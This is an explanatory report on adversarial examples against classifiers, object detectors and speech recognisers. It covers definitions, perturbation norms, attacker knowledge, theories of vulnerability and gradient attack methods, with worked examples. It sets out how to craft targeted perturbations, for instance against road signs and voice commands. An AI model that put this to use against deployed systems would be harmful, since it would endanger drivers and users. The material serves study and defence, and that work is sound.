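# Targeted and non-targeted adversarial examples, and the risks they pose to driving and speech recognition

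## Classifiers, perturbations and the two kinds of adversarial example

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong, although a person would still read it correctly. For example, a faint pattern added to a photograph of a stop sign can make image-recognition software label it as something else, while any driver would still recognize the sign. Researchers call an adversarial example non-targeted if it only has to produce some wrong answer, and targeted if it has to produce a particular wrong answer that the attacker chose. The difference matters a good deal when a machine acts on the answer, as a car does with a road sign or a voice assistant with a spoken command.

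### What a classifier computes

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the function's parameters, often many millions of numbers, until its outputs fit a large set of labelled examples. The input is a vector (a list of numbers). *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) represents a grey image of h by w pixels as h × w brightness values between 0 and 1, and a colour image as three such values per pixel.

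A neural network uses this list to compute one raw score, called a logit, for each class. As a last step, the softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1 and so behave like probabilities. Suppose a classifier for three road signs gives a photograph the logits 4.0 for "stop", 2.5 for "give way" and 1.0 for "speed limit". Softmax turns these into 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9%. The classifier outputs the most probable class, "stop", which is also the class with the highest logit because softmax keeps the order of the scores.

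An attacker can change the answer by raising another logit above the one for "stop", even if the evidence for "stop" remains. To do this, the attacker uses the logit's gradient, which lists how fast the logit would rise if each number in the input went up a little. Together, these rates give the direction in which the logit rises fastest. Training uses gradients to adjust the parameters, while an attacker uses them to adjust the pixels and leaves the parameters unchanged.

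### Perturbations and budgets

The perturbation is the difference between the altered input and the original. Attackers and testers cap its size with a budget, usually written ε (epsilon), and measure that size with a rule called a norm. Three norms are widely used. L0 is the number of pixels that changed. L2 is the straight-line distance between the two inputs, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single pixel.

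Take an image of four grey pixels, (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8), and two ways of altering it:

| Perturbation | Altered image | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.4, 0, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8) | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.7) | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Whether a perturbation counts as small depends on the norm. A budget of one pixel in L0 allows the first perturbation but not the second, while a budget of 0.1 in L∞ does the reverse.

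Many papers on images use L∞ and write the budget as a fraction of 255, because a common image format stores each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, justified using L∞ on the grounds that such a format discards detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to smaller changes.

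All three norms are imperfect proxies for what a person would notice. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that closeness in a norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. For example, shifting a row of fine stripes, (0, 1, 0, 1), by one pixel gives (1, 0, 1, 0). In every norm, this is the largest change possible for a four-pixel image, yet hardly anyone would see the shift in a large picture. Conversely, *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) describes a change that removes a few important edges, which keeps the norm small but makes people see something different. Habit seems to explain much of the reliance on norms. Of 32 papers surveyed in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), 27 used pixel norms, and half of those did so because earlier papers had.

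Tests on people show that attacks with the same perturbation budget can differ in how easy they are to see. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, showed 330 people clean and perturbed photographs of birds and asked which were which. Participants missed most changes of 1/255 and detected more than 80% of those at 8/255. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, ran a similar test on images altered by their own method, and people detected only 27.4% at 8/255. Part of the gap may come from the set-up, since Redgrave and Czajka's participants saw each bird in five versions and could compare them. But the method of attack matters too. In a second test, Zhao and colleagues showed ten people images from four attack methods, all at 16/255,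 and told them to pick out the most perturbed half. They picked 84% of the images from one method and 30% from another. The forced choice fixes the average at 50%, so these figures rank the methods but do not measure how visible each one is.

### The two definitions

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-Box Attacks*, state both definitions for a classifier f and an image x with true label y. They write x∗ for the altered image, d for the distance between the two images and B for the budget. They assume that the classifier labels the original image correctly, so f(x) = y.

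- **Non-targeted:** f(x∗) ≠ y, with d(x, x∗) ≤ B.
- **Targeted:** f(x∗) = t, with d(x, x∗) ≤ B, for a label t that the attacker has chosen and that differs from y.

Every successful targeted attack is also a successful non-targeted one, because if f(x∗) = t and t ≠ y, then f(x∗) ≠ y. But a non-targeted attack can succeed without producing a particular target class. Suppose a perturbation changes the logits for a stop sign to 2.9 for "stop", 3.1 for "give way" and 1.2 for "speed limit". The classifier now outputs "give way", which is a success for a non-targeted attack but a failure for a targeted attack aimed at "speed limit".

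The smallest perturbation that causes any error is therefore never larger than the smallest one that causes a chosen error. Carlini and Wagner describe a non-targeted attack as, in effect, a shortcut for running a targeted attack on every wrong label and keeping the closest result. On ImageNet, a standard photograph collection whose usual test has 1,000 classes, a non-targeted attacker can succeed with any of 999 wrong labels, while a targeted attacker needs one particular label. The ordering of perturbation sizes holds for the best possible attacks, but a poor non-targeted method can still need a larger perturbation than a good targeted one. The definitions also don't determine how large the difference in difficulty is.

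The success rate of a targeted attack depends partly on the choice of the target class t. Carlini and Wagner distinguish a random target, the easiest target for the given image and the hardest. Liu and colleagues picked targets by hand that were far in meaning from the true label. Targeted success rates are hard to compare if the researchers chose their targets differently, and they are not comparable with non-targeted rates, which count any error.

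*Adversarial Examples*, a survey by Yuan, He and colleagues (2017), notes that the distinction between targeted and non-targeted attacks disappears with only two classes, because there is only one wrong answer. With many classes, the distinction can separate two crimes. In the survey's example of face recognition, someone evading identification needs the system to identify them as anybody else ("dodging"), while someone trying to get in on another person's authorisation needs it to identify them as that person ("impersonation").

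Many papers write "untargeted" instead of "non-targeted". Some older security papers call an attack "targeted" when it aims at particular inputs or users, whatever the resulting error. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, keep that older sense and use "specific" and "generic" errors for what this report calls targeted and non-targeted.

### Speech and object detection

A speech recogniser returns a whole transcript. Read strictly, the non-targeted definition requires only one wrong word, whereas the targeted definition requires the attacker's entire sentence. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^20 possible five-word transcripts, and all but one count as errors. The two requirements therefore differ much more for speech than for a classifier of road signs. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) cites a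 targeted attack that produces a waveform that is very similar to an existing recording but is transcribed as any text the attacker chooses. Carlini and Wagner do not count sound that a machine transcribes as speech and a person hears as noise as an adversarial example, because it does not resemble any original input.

Cars need more than a classifier because a camera image contains many things. An object detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class and a confidence score. An appearing attack, which roughly matches a targeted adversarial example, makes the detector report a chosen object that is not there, such as a stop sign on an empty road. A hiding attack, which roughly matches a non-targeted one, stops the detector from reporting an object that is there.

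The appearing attack is the closer match, since the attacker chooses the class that the detector must report. Hiding resembles a non-targeted attack in that the attacker only wants the true answer gone, but it is also targeted in that it steers the detector towards one particular output, "no object". The detector also has to decide whether something is there at each spot in the image, and with only two possible answers, targeted and non-targeted attacks are the same. Getting a stop sign reported as a give-way sign is a success for a non-targeted attack on a classifier, but it may or may not count as one for a hiding attack, depending on the experimenter's criterion. Yuan and colleagues use the older terms false positive and false negative, which fit appearing and hiding better than "targeted" and "non-targeted" do.

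### What the attacker knows

Biggio and Roli list four things an attacker might know about a model: its training data, the features it takes as input, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters. In a white-box attack the attacker knows all four and can compute exact gradients. Few outsiders have such access to a commercial product, but researchers study white-box attacks because they show the worst that could happen.

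In a black-box attack, the attacker cannot access the model's parameters. Some black-box attackers can still query the model and see its outputs. NIST distinguishes systems that return scores, from which an attacker can estimate the gradient, from systems that return only the final label, which reveal less information. Attackers who cannot query the model must rely on transfer, which means computing an adversarial example on a surrogate, a model they can inspect, and hoping that it also works on the real one. Many "gray-box" cases fall between full knowledge and none, such as when an attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters.

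Even an attacker with "no knowledge" of a classifier usually knows something about it. Biggio and Roli observe that anyone attacking an image classifier knows it takes pixels as input, and anyone who knows its task can guess what kind of pictures it was trained on. The same is true of a classifier that reads road signs for a car.

### Errors, noise and poisoned data

Classifiers make mistakes even without an attacker. An image-recognition network that Redgrave and Czajka trained in the ordinary way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, labelled 91.67% of clean test images correctly. Under attack, its accuracy fell to 39.15% at a perturbation budget of 1/255, to 6.46% at 2/255 and to zero at 8/255. Liu and colleagues count only the errors an attack adds, by requiring f(x) = y, meaning that the classifier labels the original image correctly. Without that condition,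 as Carlini and Wagner remark, an attack on a classifier with 80% accuracy would succeed on a fifth of the images without changing them.

Random noise disturbs a classifier much less than a calculated perturbation does. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) compared the two on handwritten digits. Noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Adversarial perturbations with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero. Random changes raise a score at some pixels and lower it at others, so their effects mostly cancel out, whereas an attacker chooses changes that all push the score the same way.

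A poisoning attack tampers with the training data, or with the model itself, so that training produces a faulty classifier. An adversarial example changes only the input to a model in use, which is why security researchers also call it an evasion attack. An attacker who puts a sticker on a road sign, for example, needs no access to the manufacturer's data.

### Origin

Evasion is older than the term "adversarial example". Biggio and Roli trace the field to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the words of an email could get spam past a linear filter. In 2013 two groups independently used gradients to find such changes. Biggio, Corona and colleagues, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013), attacked malicious-PDF detectors, which have only two classes and so leave no target to choose. Szegedy and colleagues worked on deep networks for images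 and coined the term. Their attack was targeted, since they looked for the smallest perturbation that yields a given label. In one set of their examples, the network labelled every altered photograph "ostrich". A year later Goodfellow and colleagues published a much faster method, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, within an L∞ budget. In this form the method is non-targeted, because the step is chosen to raise the model's error on the true label.

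## Theory: why a small change can alter a classifier's answer

A classifier adds up evidence from a very large number of inputs, and an attacker can change all of them slightly at once. In a linear classifier, the simplest kind, this alone is enough to produce adversarial examples, and geometry gives the exact distance an example must move for a non-targeted or targeted attack to succeed. Neural networks are more complicated, and researchers still disagree about why small perturbations change their answers so easily.

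### Many small changes that add up

A linear classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of its inputs:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. Suppose an attacker may change every input by at most ε and wants to raise z. Raising an input by ε changes the score by ε times its weight, so the attacker should raise the inputs with positive weights and lower those with negative weights. Each input then adds ε|wᵢ|, and the score rises in total by

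ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Goodfellow and colleagues write the change in the score as εmn, where m is the average absolute weight and n is the number of inputs. As n grows, the perturbation's L∞ size stays at ε, but its effect on the score increases.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has n = 150,528 values. If every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01, and ε is 1/255, the smallest step an ordinary image file can store, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. If the other logits stay the same, the odds of that class under softmax increase 365-fold. Changes of the same size with random signs typically shift the score by only 0.01 ÷ 255 × √150,528, or about 0.015. Knowing the signs of the weights therefore makes the attacker's perturbation √n times as effective, or 388 times in this example.

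The example assumes that the weights don't shrink as images get larger. Training on larger images may produce smaller weights, since otherwise the scores of ordinary images would grow too. If the weights shrink in proportion to 1/√n, the effect of random changes stays constant, while the attacker's effect still grows as √n. If they shrink in proportion to 1/n, the attacker gains nothing from a larger image. The arithmetic therefore shows that linearity can produce adversarial examples, but only tests on trained classifiers can show whether it does so in practice.

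Experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues suggest that nearly linear behaviour can make a classifier vulnerable to small changes. The usual explanations at the time were the extreme non-linearity of deep networks and overfitting to the training data. A plain linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with 1.6% error reached 99% error when they changed each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range, which leaves such digits readable. They also moved a digit steadily along the attack direction and plotted the ten logits of a deep network. The plots were made up of nearly straight pieces, and the wrong answers held over a wide range of sizes of change. This is not very surprising, because designers choose network components that behave almost linearly to make training easier. A different type of network, whose units respond only close to particular points, still mislabelled 55.4% of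 the altered digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%.

Attacks that recompute the gradient after every step are well known to be much more effective than a single step along the gradient's sign, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. The linear account doesn't explain this difference, because one step would work as well as many small ones if networks were linear. The bends between the straight pieces must therefore matter. A linear approximation describes a network well near a given image but poorly further away.

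### The distance to any error and to a chosen one

For a linear classifier, the difference between the two kinds of attack comes down to two distances. Write z_k for the logit of class k, w_k for its weights and y for the true class. The lead of y over k shrinks fastest when the input moves in the direction w_k − w_y, and it shrinks by ‖w_y − w_k‖, the length of that vector, for each unit of distance. Class k therefore draws level with y after a distance of

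(z_y − z_k) ÷ ‖w_y − w_k‖

The non-targeted distance is the smallest of these values over all wrong classes k. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives this for L2 and extends it to other norms. For an L∞ budget, the divisor becomes the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of weights. If that sum is 1,505, as in the example above, a lead of 5.9 disappears at ε = 1/255.

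A targeted attacker needs class t to beat every other class, not only y. Putting k = t into the formula gives the point at which t overtakes y, but a third class may be ahead of both there. The targeted distance is the distance to the region where t beats all the others, so it is at least as large as the formula's value. Chan (2020), in the lecture slides *Adversarial Attack*, notes that this region is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. Finding its nearest point in L2 is therefore a quadratic programme, a standard problem, though solving it takes more than one division. A non-targeted attacker needs only one wrong class to beat y, so they can find the nearest such point for each class in turn and keep the closest, even though the set of all errors is not convex.

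A simple example is a classifier with a single input x and three classes, whose scores are z_y = 0, z_a = x − 1 and z_t = 2x − 4. The input starts at x = 0, where y has the highest score.

| x | z_y | z_a | z_t | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −4 | y |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.5 | −1 | a |
| 2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | a |
| 3.5 | 0 | 2.5 | 3 | t |

Class a's score passes y's at x = 1, so the non-targeted distance is 1. Class t's score passes y's at x = 2, but it stays below a's until x = 3, so the targeted distance for t is 3. If the target is a, the targeted distance is also 1.

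The gap is so wide because there is only one input, and x must cross a's region to reach t's. Suppose we add a second input v that feeds only class t, so that z_t = 2x + 2v − 4, and start from x = 0, v = 0. The non-targeted distance is still 1. The targeted attacker can raise both inputs together and reach the edge of t's region at x = 1, v = 1, where all three logits are zero. The targeted distance is therefore √2, about 1.4, instead of 3. More inputs give an attacker more ways to raise the target's logit without raising those of its rivals.

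Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied the non-targeted formula to neural networks by treating the network as linear near the current image, stepping to the nearest boundary, and repeating until the answer changed. They report that the perturbation's L2 length averaged 11% and 20% of the image's own length for two classifiers of small handwritten digits, 2.3% and 3.0% for two CIFAR-10 networks, and 0.27% and 0.19% for two ImageNet networks. The share falls as the images get larger, as the linear account would suggest. But the three collections also differ in what they show and how many classes they have, so image size may not be the reason.

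### What happens in larger images

Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) dealt with that problem in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* by using the same pictures at several sizes. They shrank three collections (vegetable seeds, dishes of food and AI-generated images) to between 64 and 400 pixels a side, trained 16 networks for each collection and size, and attacked them all. For the most robust network at each size, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel needed for 90% of attacks to succeed. For non-targeted attacks, increasing the size from 64 to 400 pixels cut this figure about sixfold for the food images and more than twentyfold for the AI-generated ones.

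Targeted attacks got easier too. The researchers compare squared changes. Taking square roots gives the ratio of the targeted perturbation's length to the non-targeted one's:

| Collection (number of classes) | Average target, 64 pixels | Average target, 400 pixels | Hardest target, 64 pixels | Hardest target, 400 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds (15) | 1.95 | 1.50 | 2.50 | 1.77 |
| Food (30) | 1.89 | 1.62 | 2.34 | 2.10 |
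| AI-generated (10) | 1.86 | 1.97 | 2.54 | 2.55 |

Causing a chosen error took a perturbation about 1.5 to 2 times as long as causing any error, and up to 2.5 times as long for the hardest target. The ratio fell as image size increased in two collections. It ended slightly higher in the third, where the perturbations were so small that the researchers suspect numerical noise. None of the collections had more than 30 classes. ImageNet has 1,000, so the nearest wrong class could be closer and the hardest one further away.

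Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the relative gap vanishes as the number of inputs grows. The proof uses concentration of measure, a property of high-dimensional spaces. All possible images can be treated as points in a cube with one dimension per pixel value. If a region takes up a fixed fraction of the cube, however small, almost every point in the cube lies close to it. Their bound implies, for example, that if a class occupies a thousandth of the cube, all but about a thousandth of the points lie within an L2 distance of 3 from it, in any number of dimensions. By comparison, two random points in a cube of 150,528 dimensions are about 158 apart. A distance of 3, spread evenly over the whole image, changes each value by about 2/255.

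If photographs were random points in the cube, both kinds of adversarial example would be unavoidable for any classifier that gave each class a fair share of the space. Shafahi and colleagues made essentially this argument for non-targeted attacks in 2019. But a random point in the cube looks like television static, and photographs fill only a minute part of the space. The theorems account for this by multiplying their bound on the chance that an attack fails by the peak density of the class. For tightly packed classes, that density is so high that the bound no longer limits how often attacks fail.

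However, a 2023 result by Pal and colleagues, as summarised by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues, shows that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is concentrated in a volume that shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions, and that one does exist if the classes are also far enough apart. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated these volumes for their own image collections and found that they shrink at least that fast. The estimate is rough, since they had to make most of the images by flipping, rotating and cropping the originals. Even so, it weakens the claim that adversarial examples are inevitable, because the theorems behind that claim do not cover images like these. Yet the networks became easier to attack as the images got larger, and the researchers leave open whether the cause lies in the geometry, the data or the networks.

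### Predictive patterns that people do not use

High dimension allows a classifier's boundaries to lie close to every photograph, but it doesn't explain why training puts them there. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute this to the data. Photographs contain faint patterns that predict the label but mean nothing to people, and training a network only for accuracy does not discourage it from using them.

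They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, shifted so that its average is zero. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, so it tends to agree with the label. It is robust if this average stays positive even when an attacker picks the worst perturbation within the budget for every image. A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. It helps the classifier with ordinary images, but an attacker can reverse its agreement with the label.

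In their best-known experiment, they picked a target class for each training image in CIFAR-10, computed a small perturbation that made an ordinary network output that class, and stored the altered image under the target's label. To a person, the resulting collection looks entirely mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat", for example. They then trained a new network on this collection, and it did well when tested on unaltered photographs with their correct labels. It could not have learned what cats look like from pictures of dogs, so it must have learned from features that the perturbations added and that real photographs of cats also contain.

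Two versions of the experiment address whether traces of the visible content helped the networks learn. In one, the researchers drew the targets at random, so the visible content had no connection with the labels. In the other, they used a fixed rule, such as always turning dogs into cats, so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) observes that networks can learn non-robust features even from this second, misleading collection.

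Ilyas and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They rebuilt the training images to keep only the features that a robust network relied on. An ordinary network trained on these images was fairly robust without any special training. When they rebuilt the images from an ordinary network's features instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

These experiments indicate that at least some targeted perturbations add real evidence for the target, in a form that people overlook. But Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who built adversarial examples that contain no such evidence, so a network trained on them learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* calls these "adversarial bugs" and argues that the features account does not address them. Removing every non-robust feature from the data might therefore still leave a network open to attack.

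### Interference between features

Another possible cause is how a network stores what it has learned. A layer that outputs 512 numbers can represent at most 512 features if their directions must all be at right angles to one another. Networks seem to need many more. ResNet-18, a widely used image network, has to derive the logits of ImageNet's 1,000 classes from just 512 numbers. It can do so by letting directions overlap, which is called superposition. Overlapping features interfere with each other. If the directions of two features are 60 degrees apart, activating one at full strength also registers as the other at half strength. Ordinary images activate few features at once, so these errors stay small. An attacker can slightly activate many features, in a combination that no photograph would produce, so that the errors all add to one class.

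Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, first tested the idea on small artificial networks. They made each network pass the evidence for its classes through fewer dimensions than there were classes, for example 30 classes through 10 dimensions. By the geometry described above, the best perturbation for moving an input from class j to class k changes each component of the input according to how well its direction lines up with w_k − w_j. The perturbations found by a standard gradient attack closely matched the calculated ones, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

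That clean result came from a toy model. To test image classifiers, Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer just before the output of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and measured the side effects of each attack. Turning a truck into a car, for example, also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship". When the narrow layer had two dimensions for CIFAR-10's ten classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted these side effects well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. But the two-dimensional network, where the theory worked best, was too inaccurate to be useful. It labelled just 58.7% of clean images correctly, against 89.3% for the ten-dimensional one. In the theory's favour, they also got a correlation of 0.79 without any narrow layer, by training with a strong penalty on large weights,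 which makes a network use fewer dimensions than it has. They conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suspect that superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, may be the main cause. In toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, more superposition generally meant more vulnerability, and training on adversarial examples reduced superposition. In a full-sized ResNet-18, they could test only whether robust versions had less superposition. The activations of those versions were easier to break down into separate features, which they took as a sign that they did. They have no way to change the amount of superposition in a real network and measure the effect on its robustness, so they cannot say how much of the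 vulnerability it explains.

Gorton and Lewis also interpret the relabelled-training experiment in their own way. If a perturbation works by activating many useful features that happen to overlap with the target, a new network could learn something useful from it. In that case, the experiment can't be used to choose between the two theories. They may even be compatible, since one is about patterns in the data and the other is about how a network packs those patterns together.

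Interference makes it easier for a targeted attacker to dislodge the true class, but pushing the input towards the target may also raise a third class's score above the target's. In the one-input example above, an extreme case in which three classes share a single dimension, the targeted attacker had to move the input three times as far as a non-targeted one.

### Regions that nearly fill the space

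Salvatore and colleagues focus on the target class rather than the class a photograph starts in. They ask how much of the space of possible images a network assigns to each class. They define a class's perceptual manifold as the set of all images that the network places in that class with more than 90% confidence. To sample this set, they start from an image of random noise, adjust the pixels step by step to raise the probability of the class, and stop once it passes 90%.

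They then estimate the number of dimensions of the set in two ways. The participation ratio measures how evenly the samples spread across directions. It equals (Σλ)² ÷ Σλ², where the λs are the variances of the samples along their principal axes. Samples that vary equally in five directions and not at all in any other have a ratio of 5. The second estimate uses each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and reflects the number of independent ways to move within the set. It is too low when the true number is large, so for networks it gives only a lower bound.

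For CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 values, the results were roughly as follows:

| Measure | Photographs of one class | Ordinary network's set | Most robust networks' sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | 10 | 3,060 | 250 |
| Nearest-neighbour estimate | 20 to 24 | at least 500 | at least 150 |

The paper's main comparison, 3,060 dimensions for the network against about 20 for natural images, uses a different measure for each number. When both are measured by participation ratio, the gap is even larger. The contrast also holds for the larger images in ImageNet, where the set for an ordinary network had more than 130,000 dimensions out of 150,528, against about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images to text, gave similar numbers for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters. Samples from these sets look like noise to people.

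Why would this put every image close to every target class? Salvatore and colleagues answer with a toy model, in which the set is an ellipsoid with d dimensions, placed at random in a cube with D. For a random point, the expected squared distance to the ellipsoid is approximately

(D − d) ÷ 6 + max(0, √(d ÷ 6) − R)²

where R is the ellipsoid's effective radius. The first term comes from the directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. The point cannot get any closer by sliding along the ellipsoid in those directions, and each of them contributes 1/6 on average, which is the expected squared difference between two random numbers from 0 to 1. In the cube of CIFAR-10 images, a low-dimensional ellipsoid lies at a squared distance of about 500 from a random point, nearly as far as another random point (512). For a full-dimensional ellipsoid, the figure drops to about 50.

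The researchers tested two predictions of the hypothesis on 18 CIFAR-10 networks. Robust accuracy is the share of test images a network still labels correctly under the strongest known attacks, here with a budget of 8/255, and it ranged from zero to more than 70% across the networks. As predicted, the more robust networks had sets of lower dimension. The squared distance from random noise to the set was also largest for the sets of lowest dimension, at about 600, and fell towards zero as the dimension rose. Distances from real photographs were slightly shorter and followed the same pattern. In the most robust networks, a few classes had sets of only 80 to 140 dimensions, and some samples from these did look like a horse, a dog or a deer.

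This is suggestive, but it does not prove that high dimension causes adversarial examples. In the toy model, the ellipsoid must be large as well as high-dimensional. If its radius R is close to zero, a full-dimensional ellipsoid is about as far away as a single point. The researchers chose radii to match their estimate of the volume of a real network's set, so much of the effect comes from size. Even with those radii, the ellipsoid is too far away. A budget of 8/255 allows a squared L2 distance of at most about 3 on a CIFAR-10 image, while the toy ellipsoid is at a squared distance of 50.

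The sampling method also links dimension to distance. Each sample starts as random noise, which has a participation ratio close to the full 3,072. If the set is so close that the samples barely have to move to reach it, they will still look like noise and have nearly full dimension for that reason alone. A high participation ratio may therefore be a result of closeness as much as a cause of it.

The study also did not directly test what lowering the dimension of these sets would do, because none of the networks was trained to have low-dimensional sets. Training for robustness could well have caused both the lower dimension and the higher robust accuracy. The correlation between the two is also imperfect, since one network with 43% robust accuracy still had sets of about 1,400 to 3,000 dimensions.

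The distances are more useful than the robustness scores for comparing targeted and non-targeted attacks, because the scores come from non-targeted attacks. The distance from an image to the set for "truck" is a targeted distance that also requires 90% confidence. In ordinary networks, this distance is very short, whether the starting image is noise or a photograph of something else. This is consistent with the modest gap that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured between targeted and non-targeted attacks.

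### Do people share the weakness?

People label most perturbed photographs correctly, but the perturbations can influence their answers when they have only a short time to look. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, using perturbations that worked on many different models. They adapted those models to mimic the first stages of human vision.

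Several of the same researchers followed up with *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023). In their first experiment, 38 people glimpsed a picture, such as a dog perturbed towards "cat", and had to choose between the two labels. The perturbation budget was large, at 32/255. As a control, the researchers flipped the perturbation upside down before adding it, which keeps its size but removes most of its effect on networks. Error rates were between 4 and 9 percentage points higher with the real perturbation than with the flipped one. The researchers acknowledge that the perturbation may simply have covered up useful parts of the picture, and that with only two labels to choose from, the experiment cannot distinguish a dog that looks more like a cat from one that looks less like a dog.

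The later experiments avoid both problems. People saw two altered versions of the same picture side by side, for as long as they liked, with budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. The strongest evidence comes from an experiment with 389 participants, in which the two versions were perturbed towards different wrong classes, for example "sheep" and "chair". Participants were asked which version looked more like a sheep, or which looked more like a chair, although the original picture showed neither. They chose the same version as the networks 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the bias grew with the budget. Because both versions were perturbed, the effect came from the target class and not from general damage to the picture.

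Other work on human agreement with networks is less consistent. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* found that people could often anticipate a machine's label, even for images that resemble television static. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that such agreement is weak, varies a great deal between images and people, and drops to near chance under stricter controls. It attributes the agreement to educated guesses from superficial cues such as colour, helped by the short list of answers on offer. This criticism applies less to the paired pictures, which share the same visible content, although people might still pick up a faint tint or texture that suits one of the labels.

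People read perturbed photographs correctly when they have time, so a classifier that resists these particular perturbations evidently can exist, whatever the theorems imply about random points in a cube. People's bias towards the target also supports the view of Ilyas and colleagues that perturbations carry real information about it, to which people seem to be slightly sensitive. Veerabadran and colleagues likewise attribute the effect to statistical regularities in natural images, to which both people and networks respond, more than to the design of any particular network. The effect is much weaker in people than in networks. With a bias of 6 points, people side with the networks 56 times in 100, where guessing would give 50, while the ordinary network that Redgrave and Czajka attacked got every image wrong at 8/255.

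## Experiments with full access to the model

In a white-box experiment, researchers know the model's parameters and feed the altered numbers directly into it. If the attack succeeds, an adversarial example exists within the allowed perturbation size, and the smallest perturbation that works is no larger than the one they found. If the attack fails, a better search might still find one. Neither result shows whether a real attacker could get those exact numbers into a product that takes its input from its own camera or microphone.

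### Searching for the smallest perturbation

Szegedy and colleagues posed the problem in its targeted form. Given an image x and a chosen label t, they looked for the shortest perturbation r for which

f(x + r) = t, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1

The limits on the values are called a box constraint, and they keep the result a valid image. The condition on the label is awkward to optimise, because a label either changes or doesn't, so it gives the search no hint of which way to go. Szegedy and colleagues therefore minimised a sum:

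c × |r| + loss(x + r, t)

The loss is high when the network gives label t a low probability p, and is usually −log p. The constant c sets how heavily the search penalises larger perturbations. If c is too high, the search returns a tiny perturbation that leaves the label unchanged, and if it is too low, the perturbation reaches the label but is larger than necessary. The researchers tried different values of c, each time running L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimisation routine. The root-mean-square change per value averaged 0.0065, or about 1.7/255, over 64 photographs.

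A non-targeted attacker who tries every wrong label among 1,000 classes needs 999 of these searches per image, and each search is slow. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed the method on a 2015 laptop, it took more than 50 seconds per image on one small CIFAR-10 network.

### One step along the sign of the gradient

The method of Goodfellow and colleagues took 0.18 seconds on the same network. It computes one gradient and moves every pixel by the full budget ε, up or down. The two versions are:

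- **Non-targeted:** x′ = x + ε × sign(∇loss(x, y)), which raises the loss on the true label y.
- **Targeted:** x′ = x − ε × sign(∇loss(x, t)), which lowers the loss on the chosen label t.

Here ∇ stands for the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the sign function replaces each of its entries by +1 or −1.

A linear model with four inputs and three classes is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, the input is the four-pixel image from the first section, (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.8), and the true label is "stop".

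| Class | Weights | Logit | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 0.8 | 46% |
| Give way | (2, −3, 3, 0) | 0.4 | 31% |
| Speed limit | (−2, 3, −2, 0) | 0.1 | 23% |

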